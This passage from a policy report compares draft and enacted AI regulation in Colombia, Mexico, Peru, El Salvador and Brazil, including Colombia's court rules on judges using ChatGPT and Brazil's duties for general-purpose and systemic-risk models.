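| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes |

The government did not describe the top risk class consistently. MinCiencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), the science ministry's public guide, says that critical-risk systems would be reviewed, not banned in advance. Article 5 of the bill says that their general use "no estará permitida" (will not be permitted), except in special cases such as scientific research. It also says that the listed systems *may* count as critical, not that they do. The later article on infringements sets penalties for using systems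 that an authority has classified as "unacceptable" risk, a class that the bill never defines. A company selling a social scoring tool to a city could have argued that it broke no rule until the authority had formally classified the tool.

The rule on facial recognition is clearer and stricter than Brazil's or Chile's. Authorities could use the technology only with a specific, reasoned order from a judge and for an urgent public interest, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat or pursuing a serious crime. Brazil's Senate text requires a judge's advance permission only for investigations.

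Like Chile's 2024 bill, Colombia's bill left the high-risk list to the executive, although Colombia's at least named eight fields to start from. These closely follow the EU's but leave out credit scoring, insurance pricing and border control, which the authority could have added after a public consultation.

Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier examples had used its CV filter in Bogotá. Once the authority had listed hiring software, the chain would have had to carry out the impact assessment, because Article 6 gives this duty to the deployer. In Brazil the duty is clearest for the developer. The chain would have had to describe the filter, check it for discrimination, examine the quality of its data, and repeat the assessment at least once a year. Giving the deployer this duty makes sense for checking how the chain uses the filter. But only the software firm knows what data it trained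 the filter on, so the chain would have depended on the firm for much of the information.

One of the rapporteurs' changes could have mattered more than any of this. The government's text said that companies *could* test high-risk systems in a regulatory sandbox, and the December version says that they *must*. In the EU, sandboxes are voluntary. If Colombia had applied the new wording literally, a committee led by the science ministry would have had to supervise a trial of every CV filter, exam-marking program and benefits system in the country. The note beside the change describes it only as a correction of the verb, so the rapporteurs may not have noticed how large it was.

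The bill also had a very wide reach. It covered any system developed or used in Colombia or affecting people there, and any system that used data, works or information from people or organisations based in the country. It would therefore have covered a language model trained in California on a Bogotá newspaper's website, even if nobody in Colombia used the model. Colombia could hardly have enforced that rule, since its strongest measure against a foreign company was to block access to the system within the country.

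### A ministry as regulator

PL 043 would make the science ministry the National Authority for AI. The ministry would write the detailed rules within 24 months, chair a committee of other ministries, academics, companies and civil society, and issue binding opinions on how risky a system is. An unpaid council of experts would advise the government.

The congressional report defends this choice as a way to bring together rules and expertise now scattered among public bodies. The ministry knows the technology better than most of the government does, and using it avoids the cost of a new agency. But its main job is to promote science and innovation, and it has little experience of supervising companies. It also answers to the president, so it would be more open to political pressure than Brazil's ANPD, which is a separate agency.

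It is less clear who would have imposed the fines. An article in the filed version named SIC as supervisor for data protection, consumers and competition, and called the ministry's opinions non-binding, which contradicted an earlier article. The rapporteurs removed the contradiction by deleting the article that named SIC, although their own summary still describes SIC's role. The remaining text refers to "competent authorities". Where no sector authority existed, the ministry could offer guidance and evaluate systems, but the text does not expressly let it impose fines. The employer with a biased CV filter might therefore have faced little more than a warning.

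Fines could reach 3,000 monthly minimum wages, about 4.3 billion pesos or US$1.1 million at the 2025 wage, a little below Chile's maximum and far below the EU's. But authorities could repeat the fine while the breach continued, suspend a company's activities for up to two years or shut the system down. They would normally have had to try guidance and warnings first. Public bodies would have been exempt, with their cases going to the Procuraduría, which disciplines officials.

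The bill dealt with jobs more fully than Brazil's does. An employer whose AI system displaced workers or substantially changed their work would have had to offer them a new post or training. The rapporteurs left the labour ministry to define a substantial change, which avoids the problem the Brazilian lawyers found with the undefined term "mass dismissal".

### The new Congress and government

Legislators had already filed new AI bills when the next government, under President Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026. In Revista Raya, Lozano counted at least three general AI bills within a month of PL 043's end, but mentioned two in October. One of these is a Senate bill by John Amaya Rodríguez.

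Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) quotes three lawyers on the refiled bill, PL 025 of 2026. Adolfo Gómez said that it largely repeats the old bill, PL 043, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. Those changes are probably small, because PL 043 already contained both principles. Sergio Michelsen explained that Congress cannot resume PL 043 where it stopped and would have to hold every debate again. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla expected the new government not to support the refiled text as it stands, because he thought it could harm the sector.

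If Villegas-Carrasquilla is right, PL 025 is in a worse position than PL 043, which had a president's support and still did not reach a vote. PL 025 has until June 2027 to get through its first debate. Lozano also complains that none of the new bills deals with who loses a job to AI. That may be unfair to PL 025, which probably kept the old chapter on workers if it copied most of the text. Centro Democrático, a right-wing party, has a separate proposal on AI at work, *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026), so the subject is not confined to the left.

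A revived bill would have to deal with cases like one reported by Revista Raya. The investigator Camilo Andrés García found a Facebook page with 1,146 AI-made videos and 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned De la Espriella, and all fifty favoured his government, using reporters and witnesses who do not exist. García did not identify who ran the page and found no link to the government or the campaign. Facebook had labelled the videos as AI content, but some viewers still thought the events were real. PL 043 would have required little more than that label, and only for content that closely resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so it might not have covered an invented witness in an invented street.

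### A court writes rules for judges

Colombia's Constitutional Court has done more than Congress to regulate judges' use of AI. The case began when a mother sued her health insurer for charging fees for her autistic son's treatment and refusing to pay for all his transport. She used a *tutela*, a fast procedure that lets anyone ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. A municipal court ruled for her in December 2022. On 30 January 2023 a second judge upheld that decision and included in his ruling ChatGPT 3.5's answers to his legal questions.

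The Constitutional Court chose the case for review and considered whether a person or a program had decided it. Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found no violation of due process. The judge had stated his position, identified the relevant law and precedent, and resolved the case before he consulted ChatGPT, so the program had not replaced him. He had also kept the boy's personal data out of his questions. But the Court found that he had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility.

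This reasoning depends on the order of the text. A judge could ask ChatGPT for an answer, write the legal argument afterwards and put the questions at the end, and the ruling would look the same. The Court could not examine the judge's thinking, so future cases will have to rely mainly on the principle of transparency. If judges record what they asked and when, a higher court can check.

The Court issued six orders. Three concerned the boy, and improved on what the lower courts had given him. The insurer had 48 hours to authorise transport for all the care he needed and to make sure that clinics stopped charging him. The other three set rules for the judiciary:

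- Judges should assess whether they are using tools such as ChatGPT properly, and everyone who works in the judiciary must follow twelve principles. These include privacy, verification, human control and not letting a program replace human reasoning.
- The Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, had four months to publish a guide on generative AI.
- The council had to send the ruling to every court and continue training staff.

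The council carried out the last order quickly. Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) went to judicial staff across the country on 23 September. The council issued the guide in December in *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024), which mentions a survey in which 91.68% of respondents thought guidelines were necessary. A *tutela* ruling normally binds only the parties, but the council noted that this one had *inter comunis* effects, meaning it also applies to others in the same situation.

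The Court therefore produced something close to a regulation within two years of the contested judgment. It had advantages that Congress lacks, since three judges had to agree instead of two chambers, a real case had shown them the problem, and they were writing rules for their own profession. Because the rules covered only that profession, the Court could tell judges to check what ChatGPT writes, but the ruling placed no duties on OpenAI, hospitals or employers.

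Later decisions suggest that the courts take the subject seriously. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's civil chamber sanctioned a lawyer whose appeal relied on legal material that an AI tool had invented. The headline refers to employees, but the ruling concerned the lawyer's duty to check his sources. In another case, a court uploaded a signed draft judgment, partly written with generative AI, before the trial was over. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the Supreme Court gave the case to another judge, mainly because the draft cast doubt on the lower court's neutrality. The same concern would have applied if a person had written the whole draft.

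### Can Mexico's Congress regulate AI?

Before Mexico can pass a national AI law, it has to settle whether its Congress has the power to do so. Article 124 of the Constitution leaves to the states every power not expressly given to the federal authorities. Article 73 lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, including commerce, labour, banking, telecommunications, the internet and the protection of personal data, but in early 2026 the list did not include AI.

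The dispute is partly about what kind of law Congress wants. A *ley federal* (federal law) applies in fields already under federal authority. Congress could probably pass one on AI by combining its existing powers, and it would cover a bank's credit scoring or a supermarket's CV filter. A *ley general* (general law) also binds the states and municipalities and divides the work among the three levels of government. Mexican lawyers usually hold that Congress needs express authority to pass a general law. Without that authority, a state government could challenge rules on its own police cameras, schools or benefits offices.

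Those who think Congress can already act point out that nobody amended the Constitution to mention search engines or online shops before Congress regulated them. That is a good argument for a law on companies, but a weaker one for a law on public bodies, where some of the most intrusive uses of AI occur and where the states have their own powers. The states can also pass their own laws, and several have changed their criminal codes to cover sexual images made with AI. If every state wrote its own general AI law, a company could face 32 different laws.

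In 2025 Ricardo Monreal, who leads the governing party, Morena, in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed amending Article 73 of Mexico's constitution to let Congress pass a general law on AI. An amendment needs two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and the approval of a majority of the state legislatures. If the amendment passed, Congress would still have to write the law.

### Mexico's many bills

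Since 2020, Mexican legislators have filed dozens of bills that mention AI, without waiting for an amendment. Most would change a single existing law, for example to punish deepfakes or protect actors' voices. One of the first broad proposals, filed by the deputy Ignacio Loyola in 2023, dealt with the ethics of AI and robotics and would have set up an ethics council.

Monreal had filed the bill that most clearly copied the European model in early 2024, when he was a senator. His Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence sorted systems into unacceptable, high and low risk. The unacceptable class followed the EU's early bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification, with exceptions for the police. As in the EU, the law would have covered foreign companies whose systems produced results used in Mexico.

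Monreal called his bill a federal law, which would have rested on Congress's existing powers. His later request for a constitutional amendment suggests he came to see those powers as too narrow, at least for a law that would bind the states. The Senate did not vote on the bill before its term ended in August 2024.

### The regulators disappear

Monreal's bill put the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) in charge of enforcement, with a national AI commission to advise it. The IFT was independent of the government, had technical staff, and already supervised some of the country's largest companies. The data protection institute, INAI, was also independent and could have dealt with AI systems that process personal data, as ANPD does in Brazil.

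In December 2024 a constitutional amendment in Mexico abolished INAI and the IFT, along with several other autonomous bodies. The government argued that they were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries. INAI closed in March 2025, and its data protection work went to the ministry for anti-corruption and good governance. Later that year a new telecommunications commission replaced the IFT. The commission is attached to the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, which is part of the executive.

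An AI law is still possible, because a new bill only has to name another authority, and the digital agency is an obvious candidate. But the abolition changed what such a law could achieve. Under Monreal's bill, an independent institute would have judged whether a federal agency's system was too dangerous. If the digital agency, which also builds the government's digital services, did that job, one part of the executive would be judging another.

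Mexico's new data protection law, which replaced the old one in March 2025, lets people object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention and significantly affects them. A job applicant rejected by an automated filter could use this right, but would have to complain to a ministry.

The Senate elected in 2024 set up a special committee on AI under Rolando Zapata, which has consulted experts and officials to prepare legislation. The executive has concentrated on building capacity. In November 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum's government announced a public supercomputer, Coatlicue, which it said would be the most powerful in Latin America. As of early 2026, neither the committee's work nor Monreal's amendment had led to a general AI law.

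### What blocked each country

| Obstacle | Colombia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed bills | Two government bills in just over a year | Monreal's 2024 bill and many narrower ones |
| Missing powers | None; Congress can legislate for the whole country | Disputed for a law that binds the states |
| Missing regulators | No specialised body; the bill chose a ministry | Independent candidates abolished by an amendment of December 2024 |
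| Political interest | Strong in the government, weak in Congress | Low priority for the governing coalition |

A determined majority could have overcome the legal obstacles in both countries. Colombia's deadline required only one committee vote in almost eleven months. Mexico's governing coalition had the two-thirds majorities it needed to change the Constitution, and in late 2024 it used them to pass the amendment abolishing the regulators within weeks of the vote in the first chamber. It could have done the same with the AI amendment.

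A lack of political interest therefore explains why neither country has passed a law better than procedure does. In Colombia, President Petro wanted the law but could not get Congress to vote on it, as with some of his other reforms. In Mexico, the president's allies controlled Congress but put other subjects first. A change of government makes Colombia's problem worse, since the new one may not want the old text. Mexico could move faster if its president backed a law, but she would then have to choose a regulator from within her own government.

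## Why do European rules spread in Latin America, and where do they stop?

The AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico all borrowed the EU's risk classes, but none of them has become law. An explanation of European influence has to cover both why these countries copied the classes and why they have not passed the bills.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the EU's ability to set rules for companies worldwide without a treaty. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, list the five conditions behind it:

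- The EU's market is too large for most companies to give up.
- Its institutions can write and enforce detailed rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- The rules protect consumers, who stay in Europe, so a company cannot escape them by moving its factory.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

When all five conditions hold, companies follow EU rules even in countries whose laws don't require it. This is the *de facto* Brussels effect. In the *de jure* effect, other states pass similar laws. In Bradford's theory, the first leads to the second when exporters that already meet the EU standard lobby their own governments to impose it on local rivals, which would otherwise have lower costs. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats the copying of the GDPR as a separate process that does not depend on what companies do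 worldwide.

The fifth condition is the weakest for AI. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts after the Irish data protection authority intervened. Twelve days later Meta adopted the Brazilian policy that ANPD went on to suspend, so it could evidently treat the two markets differently. The software firm in Recife could likewise write the technical documentation the EU requires for the CV filter it sells in Lisbon and skip it for the one it sells in Lima.

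The EU's product safety rules have spread more successfully. Many of its 29 product safety laws have influenced laws abroad, including in South America, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). The AI Act borrows much of its system of checks from those laws. But a country that copies the EU's toy rules can also adopt the finished technical standards that go with them, while most of the standards for AI are still unfinished.

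### How to tell the explanations apart

Political scientists usually give four other reasons why governments copy each other: pressure, competition, learning and imitation. Each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Why a country copies | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' practice | Local firms already follow EU rules | Exporters lobby for an EU-style law |
| Pressure | A stronger state offers a reward or threatens a penalty | Laws follow the offer or threat, and copying is rare without one |
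| Competition | The country wants investment that might go elsewhere | Laws change when rivals change theirs |
| Learning | The rules worked elsewhere | Legislators wait for results and drop what failed |
| Imitation | The foreign law has prestige, or is the only full draft available | Legislators copy early, including the mistakes |

Learning from results cannot explain Brazil's bill, because no part of the AI Act applied until February 2025, almost two years after Pacheco introduced the 2023 text. The jurists learned about possible designs by studying laws and proposals in more than thirty countries, but nobody could yet tell them which designs worked. Brazil also seems to have kept provisions from the Commission's 2021 draft after the EU had changed them, which points to imitation.

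Bradford's lobbying explanation doesn't fit Brazil either. Google and Meta, which have to follow the AI Act in Europe, resisted the bill instead of asking Congress to bind their smaller rivals.

### The data protection precedent

Latin American countries had already copied European data protection law in waves. Saverino and colleagues date the first wave to 1999 and 2000, when Chile, Argentina and Paraguay passed laws. Uruguay, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Nicaragua and Colombia followed between 2008 and 2012. After the EU adopted the GDPR, Brazil passed the LGPD in 2018 and Ecuador passed a similar law in 2021, while Uruguay and Chile updated theirs.

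For data protection, the EU did offer a reward. If the Commission decides that a country's data protection is "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's, companies can send personal data there without extra safeguards. Before Brazil had such a decision, a hospital in Lisbon would normally have needed special contract clauses to share patient data with a laboratory in São Paulo.

The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision on Brazil on 26 January 2026. The decision took effect two days later, and the Commission will review it after four years (Digital Policy Alert, *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*). Brazil recognised the EU's data protection as adequate in return. The two decisions cover transfers between companies and between public authorities (European Commission, *Joint press statement*, 2026), but not transfers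 for security purposes (Kanstinger, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, 2026). Brazil is the third country in Latin America with full adequacy, after Argentina in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012 (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, *What Brazil's Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow*, 2026).

The prospect of an adequacy decision only partly explains why these laws spread. Of the eleven countries that passed them, three have a decision, and Brazil waited more than seven years for its own. Mexico passed its law in 2010 and has never received one. Legislators may still have hoped for a decision, but a benefit so slow and uncertain is unlikely to have been their only reason.

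Saverino and colleagues give two other reasons. The first is that several countries had lived under dictatorships that kept secret files on citizens. In response, Brazil's 1988 Constitution created *habeas data*, a right to see and correct the personal data that public bodies hold, and other countries in the region adopted similar rights. The second is Spain's influence. Chile's 1999 law followed a Spanish law of 1992, and the EU directive of 1995 played no visible part in the debate. Since 2003 a network of Ibero-American data protection authorities, with Spain as its permanent secretariat, has promoted the European model, and in 2017 it published model standards that cite the GDPR. Legislators in countries such as Ecuador and Chile could therefore find a European-style text in Spanish and officials willing to explain it.

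### No reward for copying the AI Act

The AI Act offers nothing like the GDPR's adequacy decisions, as Saverino and colleagues observe. If Brazil passed an exact copy of the Act tomorrow, the Recife firm would still have to meet every EU duty before selling its filter in Lisbon. Article 39 comes closest to a reward, since it would let testing bodies outside the EU certify products for the European market. But their country would first need an agreement with the EU, and passing a similar AI law would not be enough to get one.

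Latin American countries have copied EU AI rules often in bills but much less in statutes. If rewards drove the copying, there should be little in either. Besides the bills already described, Ecuador has had one since June 2024 with EU-style risk classes and a new AI authority, and a 2023 bill in Argentina's Senate uses the same classes. Yet IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (2025) reports that a group of practitioners thought such regulation unlikely to take root in the region. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds few countries anywhere following the AI Act, with only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. It omits the drafts in Chile and Colombia, but it is close to right about laws.

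Imitation explains the drafts well. Legislators who want to regulate AI need a text to work from, and the EU's is long, public and available in Spanish and Portuguese. Drafters also tend to reuse structures they know. Saverino and colleagues discuss "GDPR mimesis", the idea that the success of the EU's data protection law leads legislators to reuse its principles, terms and institutions in other digital laws. This fits Brazil, where several of the jurists had worked on the country's own data protection law, the LGPD.

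To pass an AI law, legislators have to impose costs on companies that object, and they have no European benefit to offer in exchange. That lack may therefore matter more at the vote than during drafting. But the LGPD took about six years to get through Congress, and Chile's data protection reform took more than seven, so PL 2338 is not yet unusually late by that standard.

Almada argues in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act is also harder to copy because it relies on institutions that only the EU has, and its details reflect compromises that only the EU needed to make. This helps explain why Brazil adopted the Act's risk classes but not its certification system.

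### Texts from the OECD, UNESCO and Santiago

Some rules that look European come from elsewhere. Peru's definition of an AI system, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, is almost word for word the OECD's. The EU and Brazil also drew on the OECD's definition, so the similarity between their definitions doesn't show that Brazil copied the EU.

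The prospect of joining the OECD also gives governments a reason to accept its AI principles. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have adopted them, according to IP Helpdesk's *Recent developments artificial intelligence and IP Latin America Pt. III* (2026). Four of the seven are already members, and Argentina, Brazil and Peru are applying to join. But the principles are broad and non-binding, so they have little effect on the content of a law.

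UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted, is also non-binding. UNESCO follows up with a "readiness assessment" of each country's laws and institutions, and Chile's government cited the country's assessment when it presented its 2024 bill. The recommendation opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. Peru's ban on some mass surveillance is not on the EU's list of bans, so UNESCO is a plausible source for it.

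The region's governments have written their own declarations on AI. In October 2023 ministers and officials signed the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI at a summit that Chile organised with UNESCO and CAF, the regional development bank. Pomares (2025), in *AI Governance in Latin America*, credits that declaration to academics, probably confusing it with one that researchers had signed in Montevideo that March. A second governmental summit, held in Montevideo in October 2024, approved a roadmap covering regulation, talent, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. These declarations give officials a shared vocabulary and regular meetings, but they impose no duties on companies, so legislators who want such duties usually look to the EU.

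### Peru's rules

Peru is the only country in the region with EU-style risk classes in force. Its short Law 31814 of July 2023 promotes AI and states principles. The classes come from the government's regulation implementing that law, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), which took effect on 22 January 2026 (Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026).

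The regulation bans some uses, sets special rules for high-risk ones, and treats every other use as an "acceptable" risk. The banned uses are harmful manipulation, autonomous lethal force in civilian life, disproportionate or unlawful mass surveillance, inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, scoring people in ways that lead to discrimination, live biometric identification in public places, and predicting crime from personal profiles. High-risk uses include hiring, schooling, social benefits, health care, and credit scoring, which is not on Brazil's list.

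| Duty | Public bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Telling users what a high-risk system does | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Security audits | Compulsory before and during use | No specific duty |
| International standard for managing AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | Compulsory when developing systems | Encouraged |
| Source code | Published if public money paid for the system | Published only if the company chooses |

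If the supermarket chain used its CV filter in Lima, it would have to tell applicants about the filter in advance, record the data and logic behind it, and explain results that affect their human rights. It would not have to assess the filter's impact. The specific duty of human supervision lists health, education, justice, finance and basic services, so it may not cover hiring, although a general principle calls for human supervision of all AI. Joana would therefore find it easier to get an explanation than to have her application reviewed again.

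*La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a study by CELE, a free-expression centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, criticises the exceptions in Peru's AI regulation. Police may use live facial recognition in preliminary investigations of many crimes, from murder to illegal mining, and the regulation does not require a judge's permission. CELE fears police could use the technology at protests. The ban on mass surveillance also allows surveillance that has a legal basis, unless its effect on rights is disproportionate, and Peru's Congress has passed broad surveillance laws before.

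CELE also objects that the transparency duties fall mainly on private companies and that the state has no equivalent ones. This is doubtful, because the duties apply to whoever develops or deploys a high-risk system, and the regulation's definitions of both roles expressly include public bodies. The rule on impact assessments is stricter for the state than for private companies.

Enforcement is the main weakness. Peru's digital secretariat, which reports to the prime minister, supervises compliance and passes breaches on to "the competent authorities". A company that misuses personal data can face fines under the data protection law, but if the supermarket failed to keep its record, it is unclear who would punish it or under what rule. A bill in Congress would make breaches punishable under each sector's existing rules, which suggests that its sponsors see the same gap. The government also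 ordered public bodies to apply the regulation within their existing budgets.

It is too early to judge the regulation by its cases, because most organisations still have time to comply. Osterling's timetable phases in the duties over one to four years, depending on the public body or sector.

How Peru adopted its rules may matter as much as what they contain. Congress passed a law that promised to promote AI, and ministers added the bans and duties by decree two years later, so legislators never had to vote to impose costs on companies. In Brazil, Chile and Colombia, the bills themselves contained the duties, which gave opponents specific provisions to fight.

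### El Salvador's offer to developers

El Salvador took a different course in 2025 with a law to promote AI. The law's main purpose is to attract developers, partly by limiting their liability for what other people do with their systems. It also created a national AI agency. The country had already given technology companies a fifteen-year exemption from several taxes in 2023. CELE reported in June 2026 that the AI law still had no implementing rules.

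This competition draws countries away from the European model. A small country with few AI companies has little to lose by offering light rules, and it can gain jobs even if only a few companies move there. Brazil is different because companies want access to its 200 million consumers whatever the rules, and they can't get that by moving to El Salvador. In this respect Brazil is closer to the EU in Bradford's theory, because its market is too large for companies to abandon.

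Kast's government in Chile may have similar motives, since it wants to attract investment and looks to the United States and Singapore. But it still consults foreign models before writing its own text, and legislators can imitate the United States as easily as the European Union.

### Pressure from the United States

On 9 July 2025 President Trump wrote to Lula announcing a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He complained about the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Six days later the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. It covered several subjects, including digital trade and electronic payments. The higher tariffs began on 6 August, with many exemptions. Later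 that month Trump threatened tariffs against any country with digital taxes or digital market rules that he considered discriminatory against American companies.

The tariff threat gave opponents of any digital law in Brazil a new argument, although AI regulation was not the main complaint. American critics also attack the European source of such laws. In *Brazil Should Avoid Rushing Into DMA-Style Regulation*, the think tank ITIF called the Brussels effect a form of digital imperialism that holds back innovation in poorer countries, though that description fits a tariff meant to change another country's laws at least as well.

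American pressure has affected legislation less than one might expect. Brazil's Congress passed the online child protection law in August 2025, the same month the tariffs began. The government sent Congress its digital markets bill in September, and the Chamber has now passed it. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) names Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft as companies that could come under the bill's special rules. American pressure may have made some deputies more cautious about the AI bill, PL 2338, but it cannot fully explain the delay, since these two measures advanced despite affecting American platforms more directly. It may even have helped some digital laws by letting their supporters present them as a defence of national sovereignty.

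### Rules without institutions

The strongest criticism of the copying is that Latin American countries import rules without the institutions that make them work. Sebastian Smart of Anglia Ruskin University studied 77 AI initiatives in eleven countries, examining those of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru in detail. In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* (Smart, 2025), he finds that many repeat the language of the EU, the OECD and UNESCO without creating enforceable rights or bodies to protect them. He describes Peru, which has 17 initiatives, as a case of "quantity without depth".

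Pomares makes a related argument that the AI Act depends on the EU's "institutional density", meaning its market surveillance authorities, accredited testing bodies, standards organisations and the AI Office. In a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI, Latin America averaged 43 points and the United States scored 87. She also thinks more of the region's debate should be about how to adopt AI, since the region builds few large models.

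Smart's method exaggerates the problem somewhat. He analysed most bills as their sponsors introduced them and stopped searching in January 2025, so he could not count Peru's regulation or what committees added later. A bill also cannot have a working institution before it becomes law. But Peru's regulation mostly supports his argument, since it has detailed risk classes and no budget.

Brazil's experience with data protection is the best evidence on the other side. The LGPD was also a European-style law without an experienced regulator, yet within six years of its passage ANPD made Meta change its plans. Institutions can develop after a law passes if they have several years and a government willing to fund them. Chile's new data protection agency is at the start of the same process.

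Smart also finds ideas that originated in Latin America. Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Peru have all passed or proposed measures against sexual deepfakes or other AI-assisted violence against women. Brazil's Law 15.123 of April 2025, for example, raises the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. The AI Act had no ban on nudification apps until December 2026, so Latin American legislators did not need the EU's example to recognize the problem.

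### Did Brazil's bill come from Brussels?

Pedro Ramos, a lawyer and professor who sits on the advisory council of an advertising trade body, made the nationalist case against PL 2338 in 2023. In RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, he warned that following the EU so closely could make Brazilians guinea pigs for untested regulation. He wanted Brazil to digest foreign ideas and produce something original, and to consult farmers, manufacturers and ordinary internet users as well as digital lawyers.

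Brazilian scholars who defend the bill reply that it grew from the country's own law, and parts of the text support them. The Consumer Protection Code of 1990 already let judges shift the burden of proof to the company, as the bill would. A 2011 law on credit records gave borrowers the right to ask for a review of fully automated decisions, seven years before the LGPD extended that right to everyone. PL 2338 would extend it again, to high-risk systems that only make recommendations. The drafters cannot have taken the right to a review from the AI Act, which does not contain one.

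Ramos also complained that data protection had too much influence on the bill. This complaint supports the defenders' case, because that influence reached the drafters largely through Brazilian law and lawyers.

But the local sources also have foreign origins. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already restricted fully automated decisions, and Brazil's Consumer Protection Code drew on French proposals, as its drafters acknowledged. The argument for local influence is strongest for the chapters on rights and liability. It is much weaker for the bans, the high-risk list and the rules for general-purpose AI, which have no real precedent in Brazilian law and follow the European text closely.

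The Senate did not always keep provisions that had roots in Brazilian law. Brazilian consumer law already made companies pay for damage without proof of fault, but Gomes removed the bill's version of that rule in June 2024. The risk classes, which came from Europe, stayed in every draft.

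## Would these laws reach frontier models?

Among the Latin American texts, only Brazil's PL 2338 has rules written for general-purpose AI. These rules would reach frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, but they mostly require developers to produce documents.

### What counts as systemic risk in Brazil

Gomes's November draft defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a model trained on large-scale data, can do many different tasks, including some it was not developed for, and can be built into other products. It defines generative AI as a model intended to produce or significantly change text, images, audio, video or software code. A specialised model that designs proteins might fit neither definition, although biosecurity researchers worry about such tools.

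The bill defines systemic risk as the potential negative effects of a "general-purpose and generative" system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The wording was the same in July 2025, when *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025) proposed adding three concepts to the bill's definitions. Taken literally, the phrase covers only systems that are both general-purpose and generative. But Gomes probably meant to cover systems that are either, because he had accepted an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira to extend the duties on general-purpose systems to generative ones.

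The definition contains no numerical threshold and does not mention what a model can do. Brazil's Constitution protects life and security, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify. A popular chatbot that gave women worse career advice than it gave men might qualify too. A developer could try to avoid the duties by arguing that neither effect was significant.

Article 29 requires every developer of general-purpose or generative AI to first carry out its own preliminary assessment, covering the uses it can reasonably expect, the criteria for high risk and any potential systemic risk. CGI.br, which wants this assessment to be compulsory for all AI systems, argues that it can be a simple comparison between the system and the legal criteria. That would work for a CV filter, but a frontier developer would have to run tests to find out whether its model helps people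 break into computers.

ANPD can demand the assessment and reclassify the system, as it can with other AI systems. The draft requires developers to share the assessment without being asked only if the system is high-risk. ANPD could probably also set a numerical threshold, such as the EU's, through its power to issue general rules.

### What developers would have to do

If a system has systemic risk, article 30 of the draft requires its developer to do the following before a commercial release:

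- describe the model
- document its tests and analyses for reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as this is appropriate and technically feasible
- document the risks that remain
- use only data that it collected and handled lawfully
- publish a summary of the training data
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand

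A developer could meet the duties on risk and still release a dangerous model, as long as it recorded the danger. The draft's article 31 was stronger because it required developers of generative AI to reduce foreseeable risks, and it could have helped ANPD question X over Grok's sexualised images. But Gomes cut it at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported, so it is not in the Senate text. He also cut a criterion he had defended days earlier, which let regulators treat threats to information and democracy as high-risk.

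Other senators proposed four amendments to limit the duties on general-purpose AI to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them, saying the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk. This is true of article 30, but developers must do the preliminary assessment for every general-purpose system, since they cannot otherwise know which ones have systemic risk. ANPD, working with the other regulators, could simplify or waive any of these duties, and Ribeiro could still rewrite them in the Chamber.

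### The EU's threshold and powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days to do that many. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

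The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing used in training rather than the danger a model poses. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of its ability with far less computing. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate other models, which partly covers such cases. Brazil's definition could cover them without an amendment, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they had duties under the law.

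| Point | EU AI Act | PL 2338 |
|---|---|---|
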